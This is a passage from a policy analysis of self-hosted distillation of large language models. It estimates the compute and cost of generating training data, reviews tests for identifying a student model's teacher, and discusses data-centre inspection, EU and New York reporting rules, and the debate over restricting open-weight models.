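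DeepSeek used servers, or nodes, with eight H800s each. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Some nodes only processed prompts and others only generated responses. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* gives average speeds of 73,700 input tokens a second, including cached ones, for each prompt node and 14,800 output tokens a second for each response node. At those speeds, the day's traffic required about 95 prompt nodes and 131 response nodes. Averaged over all 227 nodes, output was about 8,600 tokens a second per node.

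Outsiders soon came close to DeepSeek's results with open-source software. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a 12-node system with 96 H100s that reached 52,300 input and 22,300 output tokens per second per node on 2,000-token prompts.

Newer chips are much faster. MLPerf, an industry benchmark, has an "offline" test in which the system receives all its questions at once and no user is waiting, which is also how a developer would generate training data. In 2025, NVIDIA gave the following speeds for DeepSeek-R1 on that test:

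- 1,253 tokens a second per chip on the H200, the H100's successor, or about 10,000 for an eight-chip node. This result was unverified.
- 4,024 per chip on the GB200, from the following generation, which Nvidia sells in racks of 72 linked chips.
- 5,842 per chip on the GB300, an improved version of the GB200.

In the April 2026 round, Nvidia ran R1 on four GB300 racks with 288 chips in total. They generated 2,494,310 tokens a second, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Sets MLPerf Inference v6.0 Records with Blackwell Ultra Platform*. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* lists the same result as "up to 2.5 million". That is about 8,700 tokens a second per chip, or 69,000 for every eight chips, nearly 50% more than the GB300's result the year before.

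MLPerf results come from vendors, who have a strong incentive to tune their systems. The research firm SemiAnalysis runs its own tests, mostly under conditions closer to those of a live service. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K2.6* measured 5,601 tokens a second per GB300 chip on Kimi K2.6, which has about a trillion parameters. This figure includes both input and output tokens. Each request had 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, so only about 620 of the 5,601 were output. AMD's MI355X reached 2,831, about half the GB300's speed.

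Those tests also required the chip to send each user 50 tokens a second. Serving many requests together raises total output but slows each one. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* gives an example in which raising the speed per user from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut a chip's total output from about 5,900 tokens a second to 200. A developer generating training data can accept a low speed per user, because nobody is waiting for the answers. For R1 on the B300, a close relative of the GB300 that comes in ordinary eight-chip servers, SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on B300* reports a total of 1,779 tokens a second when each user gets 50, and 15,868 at the highest total speed measured.

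The hardware must also have enough memory to hold the model. A trillion parameters take about 2 terabytes at two bytes each, or roughly 500 gigabytes in a compressed 4-bit format. Thinking Machines Lab recommends at least 2 terabytes of chip memory for the full version of Inkling, which means eight B300s or 16 H200s. The compressed version needs at least 600 gigabytes, or four B300s or eight H200s. The smallest practical installation for a teacher of this size is therefore one server. Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, needs more. vLLM (2026), an open-source project for running models, tested it on 16 GB300s.

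### Matching 16 million exchanges

The time needed follows from a short formula:

node-days = exchanges × tokens per exchange ÷ (tokens per second × 86,400)

A node that generates 10,000 tokens a second, about Nvidia's figure for eight H200s and slightly above DeepSeek's 2025 average, would produce 864 million tokens a day. At 2,000 output tokens each, the 16 million exchanges total 32 billion tokens and would take about 37 node-days. At 10,000 tokens each, they would take about 185 node-days, or under two days for a developer with 100 such nodes.

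The table replaces the assumed speed with measured ones. A node means eight chips throughout, even when they are part of a larger rack.

| Teacher and hardware | Tokens per exchange | Speed per eight chips | Node-days for 16 million exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed node | 2,000 output | 10,000 output tokens/s | 37 |
| Assumed node | 10,000 output | 10,000 output tokens/s | 185 |
| DeepSeek-R1 on GB300, offline test | 10,000 output | 69,000 output tokens/s | 27 |
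| Kimi K2.6 on GB300, chat test | 8,000 input, 1,000 output | 44,800 total tokens/s | 37 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro on GB300, coding agents | 142,000 input, 444 output | 664,000 total tokens/s | 40 |
| Kimi K3 on GB300, coding agents | 142,000 input, 444 output | 94,400 total tokens/s | 280 |

The last two examples are probably closest to the campaigns Anthropic described, because MiniMax's coding and tool-use requests made up most of the 16 million exchanges. An agent sends the model its whole history at every step. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference* reports a median of 142,016 input tokens and only 444 output tokens per request in the recorded coding sessions used for its AgentX benchmark. At 10,000 output tokens a second, 16 million of these requests would take about 8 node-days if only output is counted, but vLLM's measured speed for Kimi K3 implies 280 node-days.

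Caching greatly reduces the computation needed. vLLM gives a cache-hit rate above 96% for these sessions, since each request mostly repeats the previous one. At the 52,300 input tokens a second that LMSYS measured on H100s, reading the input would take about 500 node-days without caching and about 20 with 96% of it cached. To get this benefit, the developer has to keep each session's cache available while the agent runs its tools, which can mean moving it to ordinary memory or disk and back.

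Agent traffic also varies a lot. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf*, another benchmark built from coding sessions, has an average input of about 27,000 tokens, a fifth of the AgentX median. Each request is only one turn of a session, so at the AgentX median of 43 turns per session, 16 million requests would cover roughly 370,000 sessions.

A big company could generate as much data on its own machines as even the much larger campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba. The campaign's 151 million exchanges would take about 1,750 node-days on the assumed node at 10,000 output tokens each, or 2,600 node-days as Kimi K3 agent requests. The agent requests would take 26 days on 100 nodes.

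These calculations match the reported campaigns in volume but not in data quality, since the developer would have 160 billion tokens of text from R1 or Kimi instead of Claude. When a program can check the results, extra attempts can make up for a weaker teacher, but they take machine time. If the teacher needed 60 times as many attempts per success, as in the earlier example of a 100-step job, the 280 node-days would become 16,800, or more than five months on 100 nodes.

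### What the machines cost

SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* lists H200 rental prices of $1.22 to $2.05 per chip per hour. The table compares the cost of renting with the list prices of two closed models for the same 16 million exchanges. For Opus 5, it uses the prices vLLM used, which are $0.50 per million tokens for cached input, $5 for other input and $25 for output. The first two estimates assume that an H200 node produces 10,000 output tokens a second, and they leave out the cost of prompts. The third assumes that 96% of the input comes from the cache, and it bases the rental cost on running Kimi K3 on GB300s at $2.31 an hour.

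| Each exchange | Rented machines | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 output tokens | $9,000–15,000 | $450,000 | $800,000 |
| 10,000 output tokens | $43,000–73,000 | $2.2 million | $4 million |
| Agent request, 142,000 input and 444 output | $124,000 | $650,000 | $1.7 million |

On these figures, self-hosting costs between about a fifth and a ninetieth as much as buying the same number of tokens. The vLLM project, which has an interest in promoting self-hosting, estimates that on agent work Opus 5 costs 14.6 times as much as self-hosted Kimi K3 and 106 times as much as self-hosted DeepSeek V4 Pro. It notes that the comparison covers serving cost, not model quality. The rental figures assume that the machines are always busy and leave out the cost of engineers' time.

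Distillers may not have paid list prices either. Anthropic says they most often set up fraudulent accounts by exploiting educational accounts, security research programmes and startup organisations, which may have come with discounts or free credits. The advisory also mentions odd ratios between subscription and API use. This too suggests lower prices, since a monthly subscription used around the clock can cost much less per token than the API. Closed models could therefore be cheaper than the table suggests for a developer willing to break the rules.

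Generating this much data costs little compared with pretraining a large model. Renting H200s to generate 160 billion tokens would cost about 1% of DeepSeek's disputed training figure of $5.6 million.

The comparison is less lopsided for small models trained mainly on synthetic text. *It's All Training* (2026) fully accounts for the computing time behind SYNTH, the Pleias dataset. Generation took 10,804 H100-hours, about twice the 4,936 spent on training. Producing the final corpus took 6,145 GPU-hours, which the paper estimates is 1/164 of the computation Meta used to pretrain Llama 3 8B, itself a small model. Generation's share falls as the student grows. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), it was 26.7% of the total for a model with 400 million parameters and 19.2% for one with 1.1 billion.

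SYNTH also used a closed model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write training sets for the auxiliary models used to produce the corpus. The GPU-hours exclude those calls. Google's servers generated this seed data, and the project then generated a much larger volume of text on its own computing allocation.

### Splitting the work between sites

Servers generating data don't need the very fast connections required to train a large model on many machines, which must combine their results after every training step. Each prompt is a separate job, so a server can answer it without communicating with the others. *PTP* (2026), a paper that generates short sequences to train a model that reconstructs prompts, calls this kind of work "trivially parallelizable across GPUs".

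A developer could therefore put ten nodes in each of ten data centres, give every site a copy of the teacher and a tenth of the prompts, and finish as quickly as with 100 nodes in one building. The sites only have to send back text. At roughly four bytes per token, 160 billion tokens take up about 640 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk. The developer could also use small sites, rented machines in different countries, and spare hours on machines used for other work.

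Within a site, the chips that share one copy of the model still need fast connections. Hugging Face notes that full-precision Inkling does not fit on one H200 server, so it needs a link between servers. Large mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, also run more efficiently across several servers. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) attributes this to traffic to and from memory, which becomes the bottleneck when a large batch of different requests uses nearly all of DeepSeek V3's 671 billion parameters, even though each token uses only 37 billion. A developer can reduce the problem by choosing a smaller or compressed teacher.

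On-policy distillation and reinforcement learning are harder to spread across sites than generating data with a fixed teacher. The student writes the text and its weights change during training, so every site needs regular copies of the new weights. For a trillion-parameter student, each copy would be between 600 gigabytes and 2 terabytes. A distant site could work from slightly old weights, though this would make the training somewhat worse.

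### What else limits generation

A coding agent has to open files, run programs and read test results, so the developer must prepare thousands of software projects with working tests and run them in isolation on its own machines. A chip can generate 444 tokens in seconds, but a test suite may take minutes. *Turnslide* (2026) avoids some of this work by having a model write a whole multi-turn conversation in one call, where two earlier methods needed tens or hundreds of calls. With the same budget of 20 million tokens, it produced 3.6 to 6.6 times as many examples. However, these conversations contain no real tool results, which matter for training an agent that must react to them.

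Filtering also adds computing time. If checking the data takes twice as long as generating it, as in *SLS-Bench*, the 185 node-days become about 555. If checking takes as much as in *Human or Synthetic?*, the judge uses almost all the machines. Developers can save a great deal of this time by choosing problems that a program can check quickly, such as mathematics with known answers.

Projects also spend many GPU-hours on data they never use. SYNTH's final corpus took 38% of the project's 16,044 GPU-hours, and exploratory development took the rest. At the same ratio, a dataset that takes 185 node-days to generate would need about 480 node-days in total.

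Skilled engineers can reduce these totals. In vLLM's tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300s, one setting that stops long prompts from holding up short ones raised the tokens processed per chip by up to 93%, so a team that missed it could need almost twice as many chips. vLLM publishes settings like this, and Niklaus and colleagues released their generation software, so newcomers need not rediscover them. A lack of skilled engineers is unlikely to be the main constraint for Moonshot or DeepSeek, which already serve their own large models.

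### Whether chip controls limit self-hosted generation

Anthropic argued in February that export controls on chips limit both direct training and the scale of illicit distillation, because "executing this extraction at scale requires access to advanced chips".

For distillation through an API, this is true of training the student but not of generating the data, because the teacher runs on the provider's chips. Self-hosting moves that work onto the developer's own chips, so chip controls should limit self-hosted distillation more than the API distillation Anthropic was writing about. How much more depends on how much data is generated, the size of the teacher and the age of the available chips.

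Export controls have little effect at the volume of the February campaigns. Generating that much data would take about 185 node-days on H200s, or roughly 36,000 chip-hours, which a company with 10,000 such chips could supply in under four hours. DeepSeek's serving system of early 2025, which ran on chips made for export to China, would have needed about a day. A company of this size could fit the job between other tasks even if the controls had left it with far fewer chips than it wanted for training.

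At REWIRE's speed of 1.1 million tokens per chip-hour, generating 8 trillion tokens of pretraining data would take 7.3 million H100-hours, or 10,000 chips for a month. A developer short of chips would have to give up a large training run to do this. With a generator as small and fast as FinePhrase's, the same 10,000 chips would need about a day, so the controls would mostly push developers towards smaller generators.

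Controls on the newest chips matter most when the teacher is very large. For R1, the difference between generations is moderate. According to Nvidia's 2025 figures, the GB300 is about five times as fast per chip as the H200, and SemiAnalysis' highest measured speeds for the B300 and H200 differ by a similar factor. Five times as many H200s can do the same work, but they use more electricity and space.

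Kimi K3 is much harder to run on old hardware. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison* gives 11,814 tokens a second per GB300 chip on agent work and 70 per H200, a ratio of 169. If 70 were the H200's maximum, 16 million agent requests would take about 47,000 node-days on H200s instead of 280 on GB300s. But the H200 figure is the same at three very different speeds per user, so it probably comes from one unsuitable configuration. Older chips also do relatively better when no user is waiting. On R1, the H200 was 13 times as fast as the H100 at 50 tokens a second per user, but only about twice as fast at the highest total speeds reported in SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* and its H200 counterpart.

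NVIDIA claims a gap of up to 80 times in output per megawatt on agent work for Kimi K3, and up to 15 times for DeepSeek V4 Pro. It also claims its next system, Vera Rubin, delivers up to 30 times the output per megawatt of the GB300 on DeepSeek V4 Pro at high speed per user. These figures are best cases from a company that sells the chips. Even if the real advantage is a fraction of this, developers confined to older chips will find each new generation of very large open-weight teachers harder to run. They could use smaller teachers. vLLM measured 70,000 total tokens a second per chip for the 428-billion-parameter MiniMax M3 on just two B300s.

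SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3* ranks four Nvidia chips and one AMD chip, but no Chinese-made chips. How much export controls limit a Chinese developer also depends on how well domestic chips run these models and how easily the developer can rent hardware abroad. Renting abroad is simpler for generation than for training because generation is easy to split up.

Chip controls therefore slow self-hosted generation and raise its cost mainly for long agent tasks with the largest teachers, where closed models also seem to have the biggest quality advantage. A few dozen older servers would be enough to generate ordinary reasoning data at the volumes Anthropic reported in February.

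## Evidence that does not come from a provider

A few dozen older servers running an open-weight teacher could generate as much reasoning data as Anthropic's February report attributed to three companies, and no API company would see the requests. To detect this, outsiders would have to examine the finished student model, the machines that ran the teacher, or the developer's reports to a regulator.

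### Testing image models for their teachers

A student that learned a lot from a teacher should resemble it in ways that unrelated models do not. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (Shi, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a test. The tester has the student's weights and can query several candidate teachers through an API, but does not know the training data or the distillation method. The tester must then identify which candidate was the teacher.

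To identify an image classifier's likely teacher, the tester trains a small generator to produce images that the classifier, or student, labels with high confidence. These images probably resemble the student's training images. The tester then gives the generated images to the student and every candidate teacher, and picks the candidate whose output probabilities are closest to the student's.

| Type of model | Candidate teachers | Accuracy from guessing | Best alternative method | The new test |
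|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 (small images) | 4 | 25% | 52% | 83% |
| Classifiers trained on ImageNet (photographs) | 3 | 33% | 39% | 67% |
| Text-to-image generators | 3 | 33% | 80% | 96% |

These are averages over different numbers of test images. The improvements of 59.6%, 71.2% and 20.0% in the paper's abstract are relative gains over the best alternative, not accuracies.

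Text-to-image students were the easiest to match to their teachers. The tester gave the student and the teachers an empty prompt and compared their pictures. Accuracy was 89% with one picture and 100% with 50. All ten students were public models with known teachers, so this part of the experiment is closer to a real investigation than the part with classifiers.

The test did worse at determining whether a particular teacher taught a particular student, which is what an investigator would usually ask. On 30 pairs of image generators, it was right 86% of the time with 50 pictures. Only ten of the pairs were a teacher and its actual student, so always answering "no" would have been right 67% of the time.

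The test also fails when the teacher has only a modest influence. Shi and colleagues trained students on a mixture of correct labels and the teacher's outputs. When the teacher's outputs had less than half the weight, a student could be as far from its teacher as from an unrelated model. The researchers left experiments on language models to later work.

### A test for language models

*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) describes a test for distillation in language models. OpenAI employs one of the paper's six authors and helped fund the work. The researchers could not reliably identify a teacher from the student alone, so they compared the student with an earlier version of the same model, which they call the reference.

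The tester collects some prompts, which need not be the ones the developer used, and has every candidate teacher answer them. The tester then measures how well the student and the reference predict each answer. If ℓ is a model's average loss per token (the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the teacher's text), the score for a candidate is

score = ℓ(reference) − ℓ(student).

A high score means the developer's later training made the student much better at predicting that teacher's text. The numbers below are invented to show why the reference matters.

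| Author of the text | Reference's loss | Student's loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher A | 1.10 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Teacher B | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

Teacher A is the more likely teacher because the student improved far more on A's text than on B's during the later training. A tester who looked only at the student would name B, because the student predicts B's text more easily, but that text was already easy to predict before the later training.

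Rawat and colleagues first tried the test on students they had trained themselves. They used four small models as students, three open-weight models as teachers and two sets of mathematics prompts, and kept the 19 students that improved. Using the test, they identified the right teacher from four candidates for all 19. When they used only the student's loss, they did not identify the right teacher for any student of Qwen3-8B or gpt-oss-120b. In one experiment, the right teacher already ranked first after the student had trained on 32 examples.

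The test also identified the right teacher from ten candidates for seven public models that had learned from DeepSeek-R1. One was the student that Muennighoff and colleagues trained on 1,000 of R1's traces. When the researchers hid R1's reasoning traces and used only its final answers, the test did not identify the teacher of any of the seven.

That failure makes the test much weaker for closed teachers, whose owners hide the traces. OpenAI's o1 ranked low in one comparison, which Rawat and colleagues caution may have been because OpenAI hides its original reasoning. They found a partial substitute: o1 and o3 tend to use unusual characters, and this tendency persists in their students. Four students they trained on o1's outputs all showed it more strongly than the comparison models did.

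Deciding whether a student had any of the candidates as a teacher is harder than ranking them. Rawat and colleagues used the gap between the two highest scores, and called it distillation if the gap exceeded a threshold. The right threshold depends heavily on the teacher:

- When they set the threshold using other students of the same teachers, they were right in 82.9% of cases.
- When the teacher in question had played no part in setting the threshold, accuracy fell to 60.5%.
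- A threshold from their own 19 students was right in only 53.6% of cases on the seven public models, hardly better than a coin toss.

An investigator could also blame the wrong company. In one set of trials, the researchers removed the true teacher from the list and used a threshold that had been set without it. For five of the 19 students, the test then wrongly identified another model as the teacher. The same mistake could happen in a real investigation if the teacher was a developer's own unreleased model, which would not be on anyone's list.

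### What the test found in well-known models

Rawat and colleagues applied the test to models with undisclosed teachers. For Alibaba's QwQ-32B, with its preview version as the reference, DeepSeek-R1 ranked first by a wide margin. The release dates are consistent with this ranking, since DeepSeek released R1 after the preview and before the final QwQ-32B. For R1, the test ranked o1 and the QwQ preview near the top. For gpt-oss, the researchers had no suitable earlier model as a reference and used GPT-2 XL, so they consider that result highly uncertain.

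They call all of these findings preliminary. Their experiments covered students with one teacher and a final stage of supervised fine-tuning, but real models may have several teachers and many stages.

The QwQ result is still a new kind of evidence for the count of known cases, because it did not come from an API company, a leak or a developer. Including it as an allegation would add a case of Alibaba using an open-weight teacher. The share of cases with closed teachers would then fall from 7 of 10 to 7 of 11, or 64%.

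Inkling would be a poor subject for the test because Thinking Machines used more than one teacher to bootstrap it, followed the bootstrap with a long period of reinforcement learning, and had released no earlier model to serve as the reference. The company's later models would be easier to test because Inkling could be the reference. Meta's Avocado might be impossible to test if Meta kept the weights private, because the tester needs the probabilities that the student assigns to text.

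### What changes when the teacher has open weights

Open weights make much of the tester's work easier. Rawat and colleagues ran R1 on one server with eight H200s, so they did not need an API account or its owner's cooperation. The tester also sees the teacher's full reasoning traces, which carried most of the signal for R1. A tester can also distil a few students from the suspected teacher and use them to set the threshold, which should avoid the drop in accuracy to 60.5%.

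A developer might train on R1's answers without ever running R1, because other people run open-weight models and publish the results in public datasets and on web pages. Comparing the student with an earlier version does not rule this out. If R1's answers spread across the web between the training of the two versions, only the later student would have seen them, and its score for R1 would rise. The test detected a signal after fine-tuning on only 32 examples, so accidental exposure might matter, although a few pages scattered through a pretraining corpus should produce a weaker signal.

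Even a perfect test would identify only the teacher, because the student would be much the same whether its developer ran the teacher on its own machines, bought the outputs from a host or downloaded them. Rawat and colleagues also do not know which model their test would identify if one model wrote the data and another rewrote it.

The owner of a closed model has an obvious reason to pay for such a test. Moonshot has little reason to investigate whether someone trained on Kimi K2.5's outputs, since it published the weights for others to use. The most likely testers are academics, regulators checking the EU summary of training content, and owners of closed models who suspect second-hand distillation.

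### What inspectors could measure

Researchers who study international agreements on AI have proposed ways for governments to check one another's computers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six layers of verification, including security features in chips, monitoring devices attached to chips, and whistleblower programmes. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) classifies mechanisms for verification and enforcement.

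Most of these ideas concern training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes excluding computers too weak for a large training run, then verifying that the rest are not doing one. It settles for this because nobody yet understands the dangers of AI well enough to ban dangerous development directly. A site that only generates data would pass this check without deceiving anyone. Small sites would be exempt, and a developer can easily split data generation among them.

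Inspectors could combine several measurements:

- Chip counts set an upper limit on how much computation a site can do.
- Electricity use shows how hard the chips are working, and its pattern over time may help distinguish training from other work.
- Traffic between chips is heavy across a whole site when it trains one large model.
- Workload samples are records of small pieces of work that inspectors can repeat on a trusted machine to check the operator's account.
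- Logs record what jobs the chips ran and, if the operator keeps them in enough detail, the prompts and outputs.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) also proposes that chips save occasional snapshots of the model weights they hold. Inspectors could compare these snapshots with the developer's description of its training run. If the weights never change, the chip is running a finished model.

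Data generation is hard to distinguish from ordinary service with any of these measurements, because both consist of running a finished model. The two differ in the tasks in the prompts and where the responses go.

### An inference-only data centre

Suppose an operator declares that a data centre does only inference, meaning it runs finished models. The site has 100 servers with eight chips each, and they run a large open-weight model all day. At 10,000 output tokens a second per server, the site can generate about 86 billion tokens a day, or roughly 43 million responses of 2,000 tokens. The operator tells inspectors that the model answers customers' questions.

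| Measurement | What inspectors would probably find | What they still would not know |
|---|---|---|
| Chip count | 800 chips, enough for about 86 billion output tokens a day | How much of the capacity the operator used, and for what |
| Electricity | Heavy use day and night | Whether the load came from customers in many time zones or from a generation job |
| Traffic between chips | Traffic among chips that share a copy of the model, with no site-wide exchange | Whose prompts the model was answering |
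| Weight snapshots | Unchanging weights that match a published model | What the model wrote |
| Repeated workload samples | The declared model gives the recorded responses | Why the operator wanted the responses |
| Data leaving the site | Up to about 350 gigabytes of text a day | Who received it and what they did with it |

The measurements would support the operator's declaration that the site does only inference, and the declaration would be true even if every response went into a training set. An agreement that limited only training runs would not cover the site's work.

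Data leaving the site is of little help to inspectors. At four bytes a token, a full day's output would average about 32 megabits a second, which an ordinary home internet connection can carry. A bandwidth limit low enough to stop bulk transfers would also stop the chatbot. If the operator trains models in the same building, the text need not leave at all.

Inspectors would have a better chance of detecting on-policy distillation. The student's weights change as it learns, so snapshots would show that a site declared inference-only was training something, and traffic between chips might show it too. A student trained elsewhere on stored text would leave no such evidence at the teacher's site.

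Inspectors could also compare the site's output with its sales. If customers paid for 60 billion tokens on a day when the site could have produced 86 billion, the other 26 billion might be training data, internal tests or unused capacity. But the comparison depends on a good estimate of capacity, and capacity varies greatly with software settings and the length of prompts. An error of 30% in the estimate would be enough to explain the whole gap.

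### What prompt logs and output tracking would add

Inspectors with access to prompt logs could look for the content signals that Anthropic described, such as many variations on one template. Suppose they read a random sample of 200 prompts from a day's 43 million. If a tenth of the site's output went to one data-generation project, about 20 of the 200 would come from it, and a shared template would be easy to notice.

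A smaller project would be much harder to find. If it took 1% of the output, the sample would contain only about two of its prompts, with a 13% chance of containing none. Yet 1% of this site's output is the work of one server, which would take about six months to produce the 160 billion tokens assumed for the February campaigns. To see 50 prompts from a project of that size, inspectors would need to read about 5,000.

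Those prompts would include customers' medical questions, business plans and private messages. Inspectors could reduce the intrusion by having a program sort the prompts inside the data centre and report only totals, such as the share that use repeated templates. The operator would then have to trust that the program didn't leak customers' data, and the inspectors would have to trust that it saw complete logs. Even an accurate program would flag evaluation jobs and businesses that use fixed instructions, as well as data generation.

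Inspectors also can't tell from prompts alone whether live conversations are used as training data, so they would have to trace the outputs. The operator could save a short digital fingerprint of every response, and inspectors could check for matches in a training set. At 32 bytes each, 43 million fingerprints a day would take up about 1.4 gigabytes.

Fingerprints protect privacy better than full logs because nobody can read a response from its fingerprint. But an exact fingerprint matches only identical text, and developers normally filter and reformat data before training on it. A looser fingerprint would still match after some editing but would reveal more about the text.

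Access to the student's training data would probably be harder to negotiate. Inspectors would need to check the data wherever the student might train, possibly at another company or in another country, and developers regard it as a trade secret. Developers might accept a system that compares fingerprints without showing inspectors the data, but someone would still have to confirm that they had submitted the whole training set.

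Under current proposals, physical inspection could establish how much data a site was able to generate and rule out a large training run there. To learn whether the site did generate training data, inspectors would need either intrusive access to text or help from people who worked on the project. Whistleblowers may be the least intrusive source, since an engineer who built the dataset knows its purpose without reading any customer's messages.

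### Synthetic data in the EU's compute totals

Reporting rules make the developer responsible first, since it knows what its machines were doing. The European Commission's (2025) July guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models explain how to add up the computation that goes into a model. If a model's cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, EU law presumes that it poses a "systemic risk", which brings extra duties.

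If a provider trains on synthetic data that is not public, the total must include the computation used to generate that data, even for samples the provider threw away. In the Commission's example, a provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the computation for all 100.

The rule on synthetic data does not distinguish between a provider's own model and someone else's, and the Commission's general principle is that providers should count all computation that contributed to a model's capabilities. The natural reading is that a company that runs Kimi K2.5 to make training data must count that computation. It could do so fairly accurately on its own machines, where it knows the model's size and the number of tokens. If it had bought the data through a closed API, it would have to guess, because the owner keeps the model's size private.

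It is less clear whether the student's developer must also count the compute used to train the teacher. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, suggests that a distilled model's total includes the compute of the larger original. The Commission's paragraph on existing models covers providers who merge weights or start from them, but a student trained on a teacher's text does not use the teacher's weights. If the blog's reading extended to outside teachers, Inkling's total would include the compute used to train Kimi K2.5, which Thinking Machines cannot measure.

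Several kinds of computation stay out of the total:

- Providers need not count the generation of publicly accessible synthetic data, because they may be unable to tell it from other public data. A company that trained on FinePhrase could therefore leave out the roughly 14,700 GPU-hours behind it.
- Providers need not count purely diagnostic work, such as evaluations. A grading job could fall on either side of this line, depending on whether the developer used the scores to test the model or to train it.
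- For models without systemic risk, training compute means only the computation that directly updates the model's parameters, which leaves out data generation.

Where the rule does apply, distillation will usually add very little to the total. DeepSeek V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, at about two operations per parameter, so generating a token takes about 74 billion operations. The 160 billion tokens of the earlier estimate would need about 1.2 × 10²² operations, or 0.12% of the 10²⁵ threshold. Even 8 trillion tokens, the amount DatologyAI generated for Trinity, would need only about 6% of the threshold with a teacher of this size. A regulator therefore could not tell from an honestly reported total whether the developer had distilled anything.

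### Distilled models in New York law

New York's RAISE Act, which sets safety and transparency duties for developers of the most powerful models, originally covered some distilled models. According to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), a "frontier model" was one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or one produced from such a model by knowledge distillation at a compute cost above $5 million. The act defined knowledge distillation as using a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities.

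This definition did not depend on who ran the teacher, so it would have applied to self-hosted distillation. But few datasets would have reached the $5 million cost limit on their own. At the rental prices used earlier, that amount pays for 11 to 19 trillion output tokens, about 70 to 115 times the estimate for the February campaigns. The cost of training the student might have taken the total over the limit, if the law counted it.

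According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), lawmakers then adopted California's definition and dropped the knowledge-distillation clause and a separate $100 million cost requirement. The amended act's main duties apply to developers with annual revenues above $500 million. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

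Some summaries of the law are out of date. One in the National Law Review, written before the amendment passed, counts distilled models as frontier models. Under the amended act, a distilled model counts as one only if its own training passes the compute threshold, so the act would not cover a small model that had learned a great deal from a frontier model.

### Who could catch a false report

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, monitors compliance in the EU. The Commission can request information, evaluate a model, demand changes or a recall, and impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers have applied since 2 August 2026. The Commission's summary of its powers does not mention inspecting data centres.

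How easily the Commission could catch a false report depends on what the developer left out:

- A developer that failed to name a teacher might be caught by a test like Rawat and colleagues', especially if the teacher had open weights. The result could justify a request for documents but would be weak proof by itself.
- A developer that understated how much data it had generated would be much harder to catch. The Commission could ask for records of jobs on the cluster, but the developer keeps those records. The missing amount would probably be too small to show up in an estimate of the model's total compute.
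- A developer that falsely claimed to have run a teacher itself could be contradicted by a hosting company's account records. If it had rented the machines, the landlord could confirm the hours but not the purpose.

Companies that build on a model can also complain to the AI Office, but they know no more about its training data than the public does. Former employees do know more, and their knowledge matters more for self-hosted generation than for distillation through an API, because an API provider has its own records.

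New York will have a new oversight office within its Department of Financial Services, but developers would have little reason to report a teacher model to it, since the amended law no longer mentions distillation. According to thezvi's newsletter *AI #179 Part 2*, a proposed federal law, the FRONTIER Act, would largely extend the approach of the New York and California laws nationwide and override state rules. The newsletter lists safety frameworks, model reports and incident reports among the Act's requirements, but nothing on the source of training data.

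### Whether to restrict open weights

If detection after the fact is this difficult, governments might instead try to limit the supply of strong teachers. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (July 2026) reported that the two companies were warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open-weight models. It noted that companies with closed models stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open ones. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, was among the critics.

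The argument for restriction is mainly about safety. The newsletter argues that open-weight frontier models are unsafe in a way that nobody can fix, and that no law can both let anyone publish any model and prevent catastrophic misuse. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* warns that student models may acquire a teacher's abilities without its safeguards, and that releasing their weights would put those abilities in the hands of hostile governments or criminals.

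The same article proposes sanctions on companies that distil closed models without permission. Open-weight releases would remain legal. The government would first restrict exports to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, then stop American cloud companies from supplying them with computing power for AI training, and finally block their assets. If "training" did not include data generation, the cloud restriction would have the same gap as the verification proposals, because a company could rent machines to run an open-weight teacher and train the student elsewhere.

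Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), published on 24 July, argues against restriction. Its signatories, who include Meta, Microsoft, IBM and Hugging Face, say that open weights spread the benefits of AI, increase competition and let more people find security flaws. They describe distillation as a widely used technique and want the law to target unlawful extraction from closed models instead. The software developer Willison wrote on his weblog that this support for distillation was the letter's one surprise. The signatories also concede that modified versions of a released model are "difficult to trace or reverse".

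Several signatories have a commercial interest in the outcome. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to companies that run their own models. Support for the letter still grew beyond these signatories, and the longer list of names in Microsoft's August version (2026) included Amazon and AMD.

Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, went further in September, telling CNBC "I would do nothing" about distillation and suggesting there could be "an American distillation regime", as Slashdot's *Should US Open-Weight AI Labs 'Distill' Frontier Models Too?* (2026) reports. According to Exame's *Entre OpenAI e DeepSeek, CEO da Y Combinator rejeita pressão* (2026), he wants a balance in which open models give people freedom and access while frontier models keep a price premium large enough to support their owners. He also pointed out that American companies may themselves have trained on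 copyrighted material.

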